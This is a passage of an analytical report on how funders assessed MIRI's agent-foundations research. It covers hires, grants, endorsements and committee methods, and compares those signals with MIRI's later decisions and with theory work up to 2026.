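Garrabrant was finishing a mathematics doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, when he accepted MIRI's offer. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) describes him as one of the most impressive summer fellows and says he was already posting new results on its research forum. He joined in December 2015, and MIRI published logical induction nine months later. In between, Open Philanthropy's reviewers read two papers with him as lead author and were not excited by either.

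His case shows that MIRI could recognise a talented theorist before most outsiders did. It had an advantage because it had watched him solve the kind of problem it wanted to hire him for. He also continued to produce work that MIRI valued, including Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without fixing the boundary between agent and environment in advance. In 2020 MIRI named them among its most interesting public research.

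A funder in 2017 could learn little from Garrabrant's decision to join MIRI, because logical induction itself was much better evidence of good research. Counting both in MIRI's favour would have meant counting much of the same evidence twice. Garrabrant was also the most successful of four recruits, so his record overstates what a funder should have expected from the next one.

With the engineers, by contrast, funders could see their credentials but not their work. Payor had spent three years at a software start-up and had a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Schlatter had worked at Google and OpenAI. These records are good evidence that they could write difficult programs. However, the aim of the undisclosed research was to find a new foundation for optimisation, which requires inventing concepts as well as programming. An excellent programmer may also be no better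 than other intelligent people at judging whether such a project would make AI safer.

MIRI had lowered some of its requirements too. It used to want recruits whose taste in research was extremely close to its own, but by 2018 it thought the new work could use a wider range of people. It asked for ability comparable to a top Google programmer's and did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. This was sensible if the project needed people to build things, but it made each new hire weaker evidence of what experienced researchers thought of the agenda.

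Secrecy made good hires even weaker evidence of good research. A mathematician considering a job at MIRI in 2015 could read its agenda and technical papers. An engineer considering one in 2018 might learn something in conversation or during a trial, but would see most of the new research only after joining. Staying for a second year was therefore better evidence than joining. Before MIRI's leaders gave up on this research as their main effort in 2020, funders might have learned more by asking the engineers what they thought of it after a year than by reading their CVs.

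Kmett was probably the most distinguished of the programmers. He had popularised lenses, a tool for reading and changing parts of larger data structures, and maintained many of the libraries that Haskell programmers use. But when MIRI hired him, it said that his research was independent of its new directions and that it didn't consider it core research (MIRI, 2018). He was designing a language for writing complex programs with known properties, and spent the rest of his time helping MIRI recruit. His arrival showed that an eminent programmer wanted to work at MIRI, but it was almost no evidence of whether the undisclosed research was promising.

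The donor Jaan Tallinn initially funded Kmett's position. Habryka cited Tallinn's support for MIRI and Kmett's presence as separate reasons for confidence, but both resulted partly from a single decision by Tallinn.

### Other reasons to join

People can join a research group without thinking its research is likely to succeed. MIRI told potential recruits that several researchers thought its work had a significant chance of improving humanity's odds of survival. Someone who thinks the danger is severe might rationally take the job while giving the agenda only a 5% chance of working, if every alternative looks worse. Their decision to join would be evidence that MIRI was sincere and of how bad the other options seemed.

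Money also made the choice to join easier. MIRI offered excellent research applicants whatever salary they needed, though it warned that the job would be "a pretty terrible deal" for anyone who only wanted a job. Habryka observed that people had only recently been able to work on alignment and also have funding, status and a stable social life. He admired MIRI's core staff for having started when all the incentives were against it. By the same reasoning, someone who joined in 2018 gave up less than the core staff had, so their decision to join was weaker evidence.

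MIRI had partly created the audience it drew on. It advised readers who found its outlook strange to spend time with Yudkowsky's essays, his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or the workshops, explaining that many people who came to agree with it had done so only after months or years. Habryka wrote that a substantial number of leading people in his community had arrived through the novel, including some of the fund's grantees and managers. He recommended $28,000 to give copies to competitors at two mathematics olympiads, and a private donor eventually paid for them. If one of those competitors later joined MIRI, a funder could not easily tell whether the research or the book had persuaded that person.

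At least seven of the ten researchers who joined in 2015 and 2017 already had ties to MIRI or its workshop partner. Their choices are still some evidence that the research was good, because most of the seven had worked on MIRI's problems before taking a job there and understood the agenda far better than an ordinary applicant would. But people who tried the same problems and lost interest did not apply. If eight workshop attendees took jobs, that would be one in ten if 80 people had attended, but only one in a hundred if 800 had. MIRI's 2019 appeal gives the number of workshops but not how many people attended them or turned down an offer.

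### Money that produces hires, and hires that bring in money

MIRI recruited throughout its 2015 summer fundraiser and introduced three new researchers on the last day, when it had raised $543,373. It told donors that further gifts would let it grow faster. The final total was $629,123. Nobody can say how much of the last $86,000 the announcement brought in, since many people give on the final day anyway. MIRI's *September 2015 newsletter* (2015) attributes the hiring of Garrabrant and Bárász to the successful fundraiser and the summer workshops.

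The same thing happened on a larger scale after 2017. MIRI's fundraiser that year raised about twice its highest target, and its *2017 in review* (2018) says the money helped recruiting in several ways. Most of Open Philanthropy's three-year grant, which began that year, went to salaries. In 2018 Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 to support skilled people while they retrained for alignment work. By 2019 MIRI had a much larger team to show donors. It asked them for another $1 million to continue hiring, and admitted in the same appeal that research progress had been slower than expected.

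A group that wants to grow needs money and should tell donors how it spent the last gift, so it is reasonable for it to cite its hires when raising funds. But it would be a mistake to treat the growth as independent evidence about the research. When Habryka cited MIRI's programmers in 2019, other funders had already paid for many of them. A group that can offer good salaries and free workshops will probably fill most of its posts whether its theory is right or wrong.

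The cost of the expansion also suggests that money was a major reason MIRI could recruit. In 2017 MIRI expected hiring about ten people to bring its 2019 budget to $3.5 million. It added eight, and spent about $6 million in 2019. Salaries made up the vast majority of its expenses, so higher pay probably explains part of the difference, although MIRI also employed support staff. Habryka himself warned that too much money can lead an organisation to hire too many people, and he recommended only $50,000 partly because MIRI was already well funded.

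### Recruits and departures that tell a funder more

Hiring an expert from outside MIRI's audience would be better evidence of good research, especially if the expert gave up a good position to work on MIRI's central problems. Kmett had an independent reputation but was pursuing his own project. Ramana Kumar, the HOL specialist who co-wrote the theorem-prover paper, came closer to this standard because he applied outside expertise to a problem from MIRI's agenda. But he was a paid research associate based elsewhere, so he didn't have to give up his career to take part.

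Departures can be better evidence about research than hires, because people who leave have seen the work from the inside. In 2016 Open Philanthropy hoped MIRI's work might improve, particularly because some staff were starting a programme closer to machine learning. MIRI credited that agenda to Taylor, who left the following year. MIRI reported that the researchers working on it had moved to other projects on good terms, and that its problems had proved less obviously tractable than MIRI's other work. Three months after MIRI announced the departures, Open Philanthropy made it a much larger grant. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, which explained that grant, did not mention the departures.

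A funder would need to know why Taylor left before drawing a conclusion about the research, and public statements may not be enough. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she later wrote that she had said little publicly about her time there, largely "because I've been afraid". A funder should therefore not assume that former staff who say nothing were satisfied. Only a loss of belief in the agenda would bear directly on the research, so the funder could ask them in confidence whether that was why they left, or whether they disliked the workplace or found a better job.

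Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, explained that he was leaving because MIRI had closed its agent foundations team, seven years after he joined. He had not yet found a new source of income, but he was mostly setting that worry aside and getting back to thinking about what he considered most important. Continuing without a salary is stronger evidence of his confidence in his work than accepting a paid post had been, though after so long in the field he was hardly an independent judge of it.

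## Combining the signs into a grant

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had plenty of conflicting evidence about MIRI. Most reviewers were unimpressed and few AI researchers supported agent foundations, but Dewey respected the people who believed in it. He had to decide how much money the work deserved. Funders in his position have estimated probabilities, chosen a sum to signal their opinion, averaged votes or ranked rival proposals.

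### Dewey's estimate

Dewey asked how likely agent foundations, if it matured, was to significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI first became possible. He first assumed that little other alignment research took place, and put the chance at about 20%.

He mainly doubted that the theory would apply to real systems, and tentatively gave it a 25% chance of doing so. He understood MIRI to be looking for axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, and he knew of no case where such a description had helped anyone design an AI system or fix a fault in one. The closest precedents were Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. Neither seemed to apply to real systems, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. Engineers would also have to approximate the theory, and the approximations might need too much computing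 power or lose the properties that made the theory attractive. The shortage of advocates lowered his estimate further.

Soares disagreed about the precedents, replying that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought Bayesian probability was a better comparison, since machine learning researchers use it to justify their methods. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of precedent. A funder who takes AIXI as typical will expect MIRI's theory to go unused, while one who starts from Bayesian probability is using an unusually successful theory as the comparison.

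Dewey then lowered his estimate from 20% to about 10% to account for other research. He was most hopeful about approaches like Christiano's, in which an AI system learns from people how to reason. Even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they would object to being killed, so such a system would not have to imitate them perfectly. It could also check with people when it was unsure. Dewey was about 75% confident that research of this kind was more promising than agent foundations, and if it succeeded, MIRI's theory might have little to add.

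He gave no formula for this step. Halving the estimate implies that if MIRI's theory would have helped on its own, there was about an even chance that it would still help alongside other research. This is plausible because the two approaches could succeed or fail together. Dewey thought, for example, that learning from people might need a theory of logical uncertainty to be reliable, though he considered this unlikely. Multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% would give 5%, but that would treat MIRI's theory as useless whenever another approach looked better.

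Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had disputed some of his figures before he published them, and he thought it very likely that parts of his analysis were mistaken. Publishing them at least let readers see which figure they disagreed with and what effect changing it would have.

### Why a 10% chance could justify some funding

The value of a grant also depends on what would happen without it. Suppose one agenda has a 10% chance of helping and is so neglected that each dollar granted adds 90 cents of research. Another has a 40% chance, but other funders would have paid for most of it, so each dollar adds only 20 cents. If success would be equally valuable for both, the relative value of a dollar is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the neglected agenda and 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 for the popular one. Dewey thought agent foundations was much more likely than other alignment research to be neglected.

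MIRI could also expand as soon as it had more money, whereas other safety grants took up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. Dewey still preferred the other grants, mainly because he expected most of their value to come from drawing more people into the field, and agent foundations attracted few AI researchers.

He also wanted enough of the work to continue for funders to find out whether they had underrated it. Suppose three more years of research have a 10% chance of producing evidence that raises the estimate to 55%, and a 90% chance of lowering it to 5%. The average is still 10%, since 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. But the funder can expand the programme if the evidence is good and stop if it is not, so the three years are worth more than the 10% estimate alone would imply.

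This argument is weaker in MIRI's case than it looks. Much of Dewey's remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from the systems of 2017, and he did not know how to get much evidence about whether the theory would apply to such AI. Further research could mostly test the theory against familiar kinds of AI, where he already expected it to fail.

Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Open Philanthropy increased its support later that year, after an eminent researcher praised logical induction.

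### Choosing $500,000 as a signal

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because it felt this would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It saw substantial value in the organisation but did not want to signal an endorsement strong enough to meet all its funding needs. The amount was similar to what it expected to give academics in the field who were good but not the very best.

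The funder warned readers that it did not value MIRI's research alone as highly as those academics' work. Part of the money was a "participation grant", because senior MIRI staff had spent so much time on the review. The funder also wanted more variety in the field. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents were unusually likely, and the funder thought it useful for some researchers to focus on how standard approaches could go wrong.

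Other donors were waiting to hear what Open Philanthropy thought, so the grant's signal may have mattered to MIRI as much as the money. MIRI did not need the grant to survive. It expected to raise $1.6–2 million in 2016 without Open Philanthropy, nearly enough to cover its projected spending of $1.8–2 million, and it had at least $2.4 million in reserve.

The size of a grant is a poor way to communicate what a funder thinks of the research. The funder's full explanation of its grant to MIRI included strong reservations about the research. Someone who saw only the grant would learn that a careful funder had given MIRI half a million dollars, but not how much of it was for theorems.

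### The committee behind the 2019 and 2020 grants

Open Philanthropy used a committee, rather than a single program officer's recommendation, to set its 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the new method, which the funder used for several of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Staff and trusted outside advisers read material from the organisations and met to discuss it. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later, and the funder averaged the proposals.

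Suppose five members propose giving MIRI $0, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $6 million. The average is $2 million, although three of the five wanted to give less. If the most enthusiastic member had proposed $1 million instead of $6 million, the average would have been $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority voting or consensus to leave room for individual judgement.

The funder said it needed a committee because it found it hard to decide how large these grants should be and to understand each organisation well enough to oversee it. Another reason was that it believed individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations.

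Open Philanthropy published very little about the results. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists MIRI's plans for the money, including research, workshops and internships, and refers readers to earlier explanations for the pros and cons. The 2020 grant was more than 15 times as large as the 2016 one, but its explanation is four sentences long, apart from a note on who reviewed it. Neither explanation gives the members' names, their votes or the total budget.

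Outsiders therefore cannot tell why the grant rose from about $2.7 million to $7.7 million. The members may have raised their opinion of MIRI, one new member may have been very keen, or the committee may have had more money to divide. An average of $2 million could come from five people who each proposed $2 million or from the divided committee in the example. Agreement among five people who had judged separately would give a donor stronger evidence than one person's enthusiasm, but the members talked before voting, so even close agreement might have come from the discussion. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and passed its work to two of its teams.

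### Ranking proposals in 2015

A panel that compares proposals can fund the best ones without deciding how likely any of them is to prevent a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran the first large competition of this kind for AI safety in 2015. Elon Musk paid for most of it. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the competition could support all the proposals the panel considered strongest (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

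Nearly 300 applicants entered, and the institute chose 37 projects after two rounds of review. MIRI submitted two proposals, and Fallenstein's, on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, was among the winners. Other winning projects aimed to explain AI decisions to people and to keep weapons under human control. The panel preferred Fallenstein's proposal to many others, though it had only a plan to judge.

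A ranking also depends on who applies. Open Philanthropy thought some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn between the rounds, perhaps because the grants were small relative to the work of applying. This may be partly why the winning projects included relatively little deep learning, the approach that Open Philanthropy's advisers later thought made MIRI's theory least useful.

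Individual advocates could influence a panel's decisions. Amodei, who later reviewed MIRI's papers, argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy later reviewed the competition and took these results as a sign that he had improved the panel. But he sat on the panel that approved the proposals, so its approval was only partly independent of his opinion.

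The review also raised the worry that some academics had applied the AI safety label to work they would have done anyway. Nobody disputed that MIRI was working on alignment, but reviewers doubted that its mathematics would help.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's case for MIRI

The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $50,000 in April 2019. The fund's managers chose grants through independent voting and discussion, and the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation. Oliver Habryka wrote the one for MIRI, so it gives his reasons, and other managers may have supported the grant for different ones.

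| Habryka's reason | Proxy | What he took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction, which he found surprising | Impressive theorem | MIRI's methods could make progress, at least in principle |
| Core staff worked on alignment when it offered little money or status | Researchers' reputation | They would often be right even when he could not see why |
| Essays, books and workshops that MIRI had produced or helped with | Researchers' reputation | MIRI was a main reason the community concerned with these risks existed |
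| Early employees of good start-ups, and a very capable operations team | Hiring | The staff were exceptionally competent |
| Support from funders he trusted, with Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as advisers | Reputation of people who vouched for MIRI | Other well-informed people thought MIRI worth supporting |

Only the theorem was direct evidence about the research, and Habryka was unsure how useful it would be for further theory. He thought MIRI was trying to develop a theory of intelligent agents comparable to Turing's theory of computation and Shannon's theory of communication, and that such a theory was "plausibly necessary" for safe AI. He did not say whether other researchers were using MIRI's results.

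Habryka thought highly of MIRI but recommended a grant of only $50,000, less than 6% of the $875,150 that the fund gave out in that round. The Center for Applied Rationality got $150,000, although he had serious doubts about its future. It had cancelled its last fundraiser and might have had to dismiss staff, while MIRI's finances were sound. The sizes of the two grants therefore did not show which organisation he was more confident in.

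Habryka was uneasy about this way of setting grants. He suspected that a few projects do far more good than the rest, and that what makes them good, such as their staff and choice of problem, lasts as they grow. If so, funders should keep giving to their favourites well after the most urgent needs are met. But he found it hard to identify these projects, and he remained confused about what more money for MIRI would achieve.

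### When endorsements copy one another

Other funders' support is useful evidence if they investigated separately. Suppose each of four funders is twice as likely to endorse a group with good research as one without. Four independent endorsements then multiply the odds that the research is good by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If three of the funders simply endorse whichever groups the first does, all four endorsements together multiply the odds by only 2.

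| How the four funders decided | Combined ratio | Chance of good research, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All four investigated separately | 16 | 80% |
| Two investigated and two followed them | 4 | 50% |
| One investigated and three followed | 2 | 33% |

The funders on Habryka's list may all have thought carefully about MIRI, but they were more closely connected than the list suggests, and their opinions were not independent. Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017 largely because of a review of logical induction, which Habryka had already counted in MIRI's favour. The Future of Life Institute had supported MIRI through a competition that Open Philanthropy helped pay for and Dewey helped run. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was founded by Critch, a former MIRI researcher.

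Habryka openly relied on others' judgement elsewhere in the same round. He recommended $27,000 for a forecasting project without assessing it in detail, because two other organisations had already investigated it and the applicant had turned to the fund only after administrative problems with other grantmakers. This saved everyone time, but a later donor who saw three supporters would have been wrong to assume that all three had investigated the project.

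A funder may support a researcher without liking the research. Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka thought such research was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment, but he admired how Turner had taught himself the subject and sought criticism. He also deferred to researchers he trusted who were excited about the work. He asked readers not to treat the grant as an endorsement of the research direction.

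Another manager of the fund, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers trying to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. He said that their research directions were promising and that he learned a lot whenever he talked to them. One of them had founded a company with him. MIRI researchers would assess all three people's work. They were better qualified than most to do so, but a funder could not treat any praise from them as independent evidence for MIRI's approach.

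### How funders chose theoretical work in 2025 and 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropic funders. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI asked applicants to explain the problem and their solution in at most 500 words and to list their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. It judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. An actionable proposal needed clear outputs and a plan for getting people to use them.

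In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told applicants that they had to pass all five criteria and that it did not prefer experiments to theory. It also warned that applicants who could not show they had delivered work in the field were less likely to succeed, so a theorist with a good idea but no record would have found it hard to get a grant.

Shortlisted applicants worked with a research sponsor at the institute to improve their proposals. A separate panel then assessed the results, because the institute expected sponsors to favour projects they had helped to shape. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the second stage and 60 won grants. Before the panel was involved, sponsors had already rejected about 87% of applicants on the basis of their short proposals. The panel approved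 59% of the rest.

The programme could find people who understood theory more easily than Open Philanthropy could in 2016. UK AISI lists among its advisers the theoretical computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, who both argue for provable guarantees, and Buck Shlegeris, one of MIRI's 2018 recruits. It also invited work in areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, and the winning projects include mathematics and learning theory. However, UK AISI now says on *The Alignment Project* website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

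The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, expects a good proposal to be much stronger on some criteria than on others. Outside and internal experts review proposals for its Safeguarded AI programme, but a programme director makes the final recommendation. ARIA might fund very original theory with no obvious route to practical use, but the same proposal might fail the Alignment Project's requirement to pass every test.

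Coefficient Giving has been more cautious about theory. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas and states that they are biased towards subjects its evaluators know. Applicants first submitted a 300-word outline. For a small grant, a fuller proposal and a short video call would then probably be enough for a decision.

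Coefficient Giving's guide to those areas sets a high bar for research on the nature of agency, the subject closest to MIRI's old agenda. Applicants need a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult questions, and the funder prefers them to connect their ideas with experiments where they can. It says this kind of work has always been more appealing than tractable and that its staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Open Philanthropy described much the same difficulty when it first assessed MIRI nine years earlier.

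The funder prefers theory that someone can check. One of its favourite topics for theorists is estimating how often an AI model will misbehave in ways too rare to find by testing. It wants researchers to try their methods first on behaviour common enough to count. If a model does something once in 100,000 runs, a million runs should produce about ten cases, which is enough for a rough check on a method's estimate. Researchers can then use the method on rarer behaviour with some evidence that it works. They had no comparable way to test MIRI's theory of ideal reasoners.

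Coefficient Giving's opinion matters a great deal because of its size. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a directory of funders, estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, the next largest listed. Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a rule that leaves some room for grants that senior staff doubt. They must agree with the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% can go to grants that have not persuaded them but that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to 10% can go to grants that meet neither test, subject to basic checks.

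The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives individual enthusiasts more power. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), evaluators specify how valuable each additional amount of money would be to each applicant. The fund then simulates what would happen if a donor let different evaluators spend the money. Suppose five evaluators each control $1 million and only one believes in a theory group that needs $1 million. That evaluator could fund the whole group and leave other good projects to the other four. If the five instead averaged their plans for the whole $5 million, and the enthusiast proposed $1 million for the group and the others nothing, the group would get $200,000.

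Since 2026, applicants to the fund have also needed an early supporter. According to the listing site Granted AI, applicants are eligible for the main round only if they have first received a smaller award called a Speculation Grant.

### The proxies still in use

Expert review remains the most common proxy for progress, and funders now often use it to judge a plan before the work is done. They also assess reputation more formally than before. The Alignment Project asks for a list of earlier work, and Coefficient Giving asks people proposing entirely new agendas to show that they have made progress in a field where feedback is scarce. A theorem can help applicants meet these requirements, but if they propose to prove more theorems, they still have to explain what those theorems are for.

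Funders have also changed how they use uptake. Dewey looked at whether researchers had adopted MIRI's ideas, whereas the Alignment Project asks applicants how others will use theirs. A plan for uptake is weaker evidence because it is easy to write. Funders now mostly use hiring to judge whether the team can do the work, which is closer to what a list of recruits can show.

Personal endorsement is still common. Manifund, a funding platform, gives selected individuals money to distribute as they see fit. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites the research group Timaeus as evidence that this method works. Timaeus started in 2023 with $143,000 from four of these individuals, including Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher. After merging with another organisation, it received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant. But a later funder's approval is another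 endorsement, and the first grants helped produce the record that the later funder assessed.

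## Comparing the signs with what happened later

By 2026, people could compare the signs with some of what happened later. Much of the evidence comes from MIRI itself, which gave up its main private research programme in 2020 and parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. It gave different reasons for the two decisions, and those reasons have different implications for how well people had judged its research.

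### The programme that largely failed

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. The research was an attempt to build AI on new foundations without gradient descent, and MIRI had hired most of its engineers for it. MIRI kept working on agent foundations, which was a separate programme.

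Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the project's theory was wrong. Bad execution would give funders reason to doubt the staff, and a wrong theory would give them reason to doubt the leaders' research judgement. If the problem was too hard, even a well-chosen team might have failed. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the project.

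Lack of money is an unlikely explanation. MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and spent just over $7.4 million that year, about four and a half times its 2015 spending. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because it preferred to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

Soares also thought alignment research had a deadline, set by the arrival of machines with general intelligence. He thought researchers should drop a project that was moving too slowly to meet it, even if the project was on the right track.

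MIRI's public theory work went better in 2020. Reviewers for Open Philanthropy had given Vanessa Kosoy's draft *Optimal Predictors* very mixed reviews in 2016, and the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a revised version in 2020. By then Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. MIRI counted it among its most interesting public work that year. The reviews of the unfinished draft had been a poor guide to Kosoy's later work, although a journal's acceptance does not show that the work matters for safety.

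### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) says it first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. MIRI's new chief executive explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than the leaders expected. Some staff had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, which made it seem more likely that dangerous AI would need few or no new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence.

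The agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024. According to *MIRI updates* (2024), senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways. A MIRI employee commented that the leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee thought it was good that the work existed.

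MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research, so its leaders were judging this theory as well as how much time was left. Yet they might well have closed the team even if they thought the theory was correct but decades from completion. If the chance of closure was 60% with a sound theory and 80% with an unsound one, the closure lowers the odds that the theory is sound by only a quarter.

Some of MIRI's supporters disagreed with the decision. One reader pointed out that MIRI was calling for a halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, and that the benefit of a halt is time for research like this. Bourgon's update also included the dissenting view that research was still what MIRI did best, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

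Demski continued working on a version of Vingean reflection that he calls the tiling agents problem. He wants to know when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, and when people can justifiably trust an AI system. In January 2026 he reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that he had raised money for 2025 and 2026 and was seeking more for 2027. He had also published two papers on trust. The earlier one treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects were known and certain. The later one let any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. He considered this an incremental improvement.

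Demski placed most of his hope for the wider project in condensation, a theory of concepts by his former MIRI colleague Sam Eisenstat. He hoped it would help define agency and alignment in terms that would still apply if an AI system changed how it represents the world. In 2015, MIRI had used its imaginary diamond-making machine to illustrate why such definitions are difficult.

Few people work on these problems. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for the third conference in its series, planned for about 35 people in March 2026. AFFINE, a new organisation, had applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little.

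Soares had expected MIRI's policy of keeping research private to speed up the work, but Demski came to think that it slowed the work significantly by cutting off feedback. Demski had worked under the policy for years, so his opinion deserves some weight, but nobody can observe how fast MIRI would have moved without it.

### The advisers' prediction about deep learning

When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy used "transformative" for AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

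Ten years later, deep learning had produced all the leading AI systems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers first train a large network to predict human data and then improve it with rewards, which has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. People can still argue about whether these systems already count as transformative, and the 20 years do not end until 2036.

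The advisers' doubts about the theory also look right so far. Developers have given no public sign of using logical induction or MIRI's other theorems to train these systems or to check that they are safe.

The advisers deserve credit for making a prediction in advance that could have been wrong. But they predicted how useful the theory would be if deep learning succeeded, and Open Philanthropy did not publish how likely the advisers thought that was. Suppose an adviser gave the theory a 2% chance of helping if deep learning led to transformative AI in time, and a 20% chance otherwise. If the adviser thought the deep learning scenario was 30% likely, the overall estimate would be 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20%, or 14.6%. Raising that 30% to 90% would lower the estimate to 3.8%, even though the theory had not changed.

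Agent foundations has influenced some research at Google, which builds AI systems. Meulemans and most of his coauthors work there, studying how an agent should learn when other agents around it are also learning. To predict another agent, the first agent has to predict how the other will predict it, and so on without end.

Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by having each agent treat itself as part of the world and predict its own actions along with everything else. Its predictions become accurate if the hypotheses it starts with include the true one. This is hard to arrange because the true hypothesis describes a world that contains the agent, which usually makes it too complicated to be among the agent's own hypotheses. They solve the problem with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about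 what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle, and answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself.

Agents of this kind can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where standard causal reasoning leads to defection. Suppose an agent believes that its opponent will make the same move with probability p, and treats its own choice as evidence about the opponent's. With the scores from MIRI's agenda, it expects 2p points from cooperating and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p points from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above 75%. If p is 98%, as in one of the cases that the agenda left open, it expects 1.96 points from cooperating and 1.04 from defecting.

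This work advances two of MIRI's four problems, decision theory and induction by an agent inside its world. It belongs to the same line of research as the grain of truth paper, which the 2016 review left out. In 2015 Soares hoped for a fully naturalised AIXI by 2020, but MIRI reported nothing like one that year. The Google paper comes closer. It extends AIXI to agents that are part of their world, and Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, is one of its authors.

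The paper by Meulemans and colleagues is weaker evidence against the advisers, because the agents in its proofs are idealised. Meulemans and colleagues point out that current models, like these agents, predict both actions and observations. This similarity is a good reason to study the connection, but no developer has yet used it to make a model safer.

### Whether running out of time shows that the theory was wrong

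Many theorists still think people will need a theory of agency to build powerful AI safely. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) argues that experiments on current models would not help him, because these models do not show the kind of powerful agency he studies. He thinks researchers already have the facts they need but do not yet understand them. He compares the work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, and doubts that Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper. He also notes that people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they could build a quantum computer.

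In a reply to Altair, a critic objected that people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. The critic added that humans and current AI models are both agents to some extent, so a good theory of agency should explain something about them. If it can't, there is little reason to trust what it implies about more powerful machines. Another reader answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that abstract thinking has produced a large share of scientific progress. That is a fair defence of theory in general, but funders still have to decide which theories to support. The critic's test would help them choose, because theorists could try to meet it now.

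Another supporter, Vladimir Nesov, answers the objection about time in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He argues that unfinished theory is useful because people could ask future AI systems to continue it. Without that theory, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' judgement about what to study. For this to work, the AI systems must be able to do conceptual research, and people must be able to tell whether that research is good.

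In March 2026 someone asked theorists how much current AI helped with their work. One replied, in *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), that language models were good at finding known results and sometimes combined a few into a proof, but were almost always useless for anything new. A later reply reported that newer models were better at what earlier ones did fairly well, and that tests on new theory were still under way. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, but it is harder to check whether a definition of agency is right than whether a proof is correct.

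A funder should also consider the possibility that transformative AI will take longer to arrive than most people expect. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, recommends weighing how likely each timeline is against how much good a funder's resources could do under it. In the example above, more than half of the remaining 3.8% comes from the one-in-ten chance that deep learning does not lead to transformative AI in time. This is a reason to keep funding some theory, but the same money might still do more good in other safety research.

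### Following up the Long-Term Future Fund's grants

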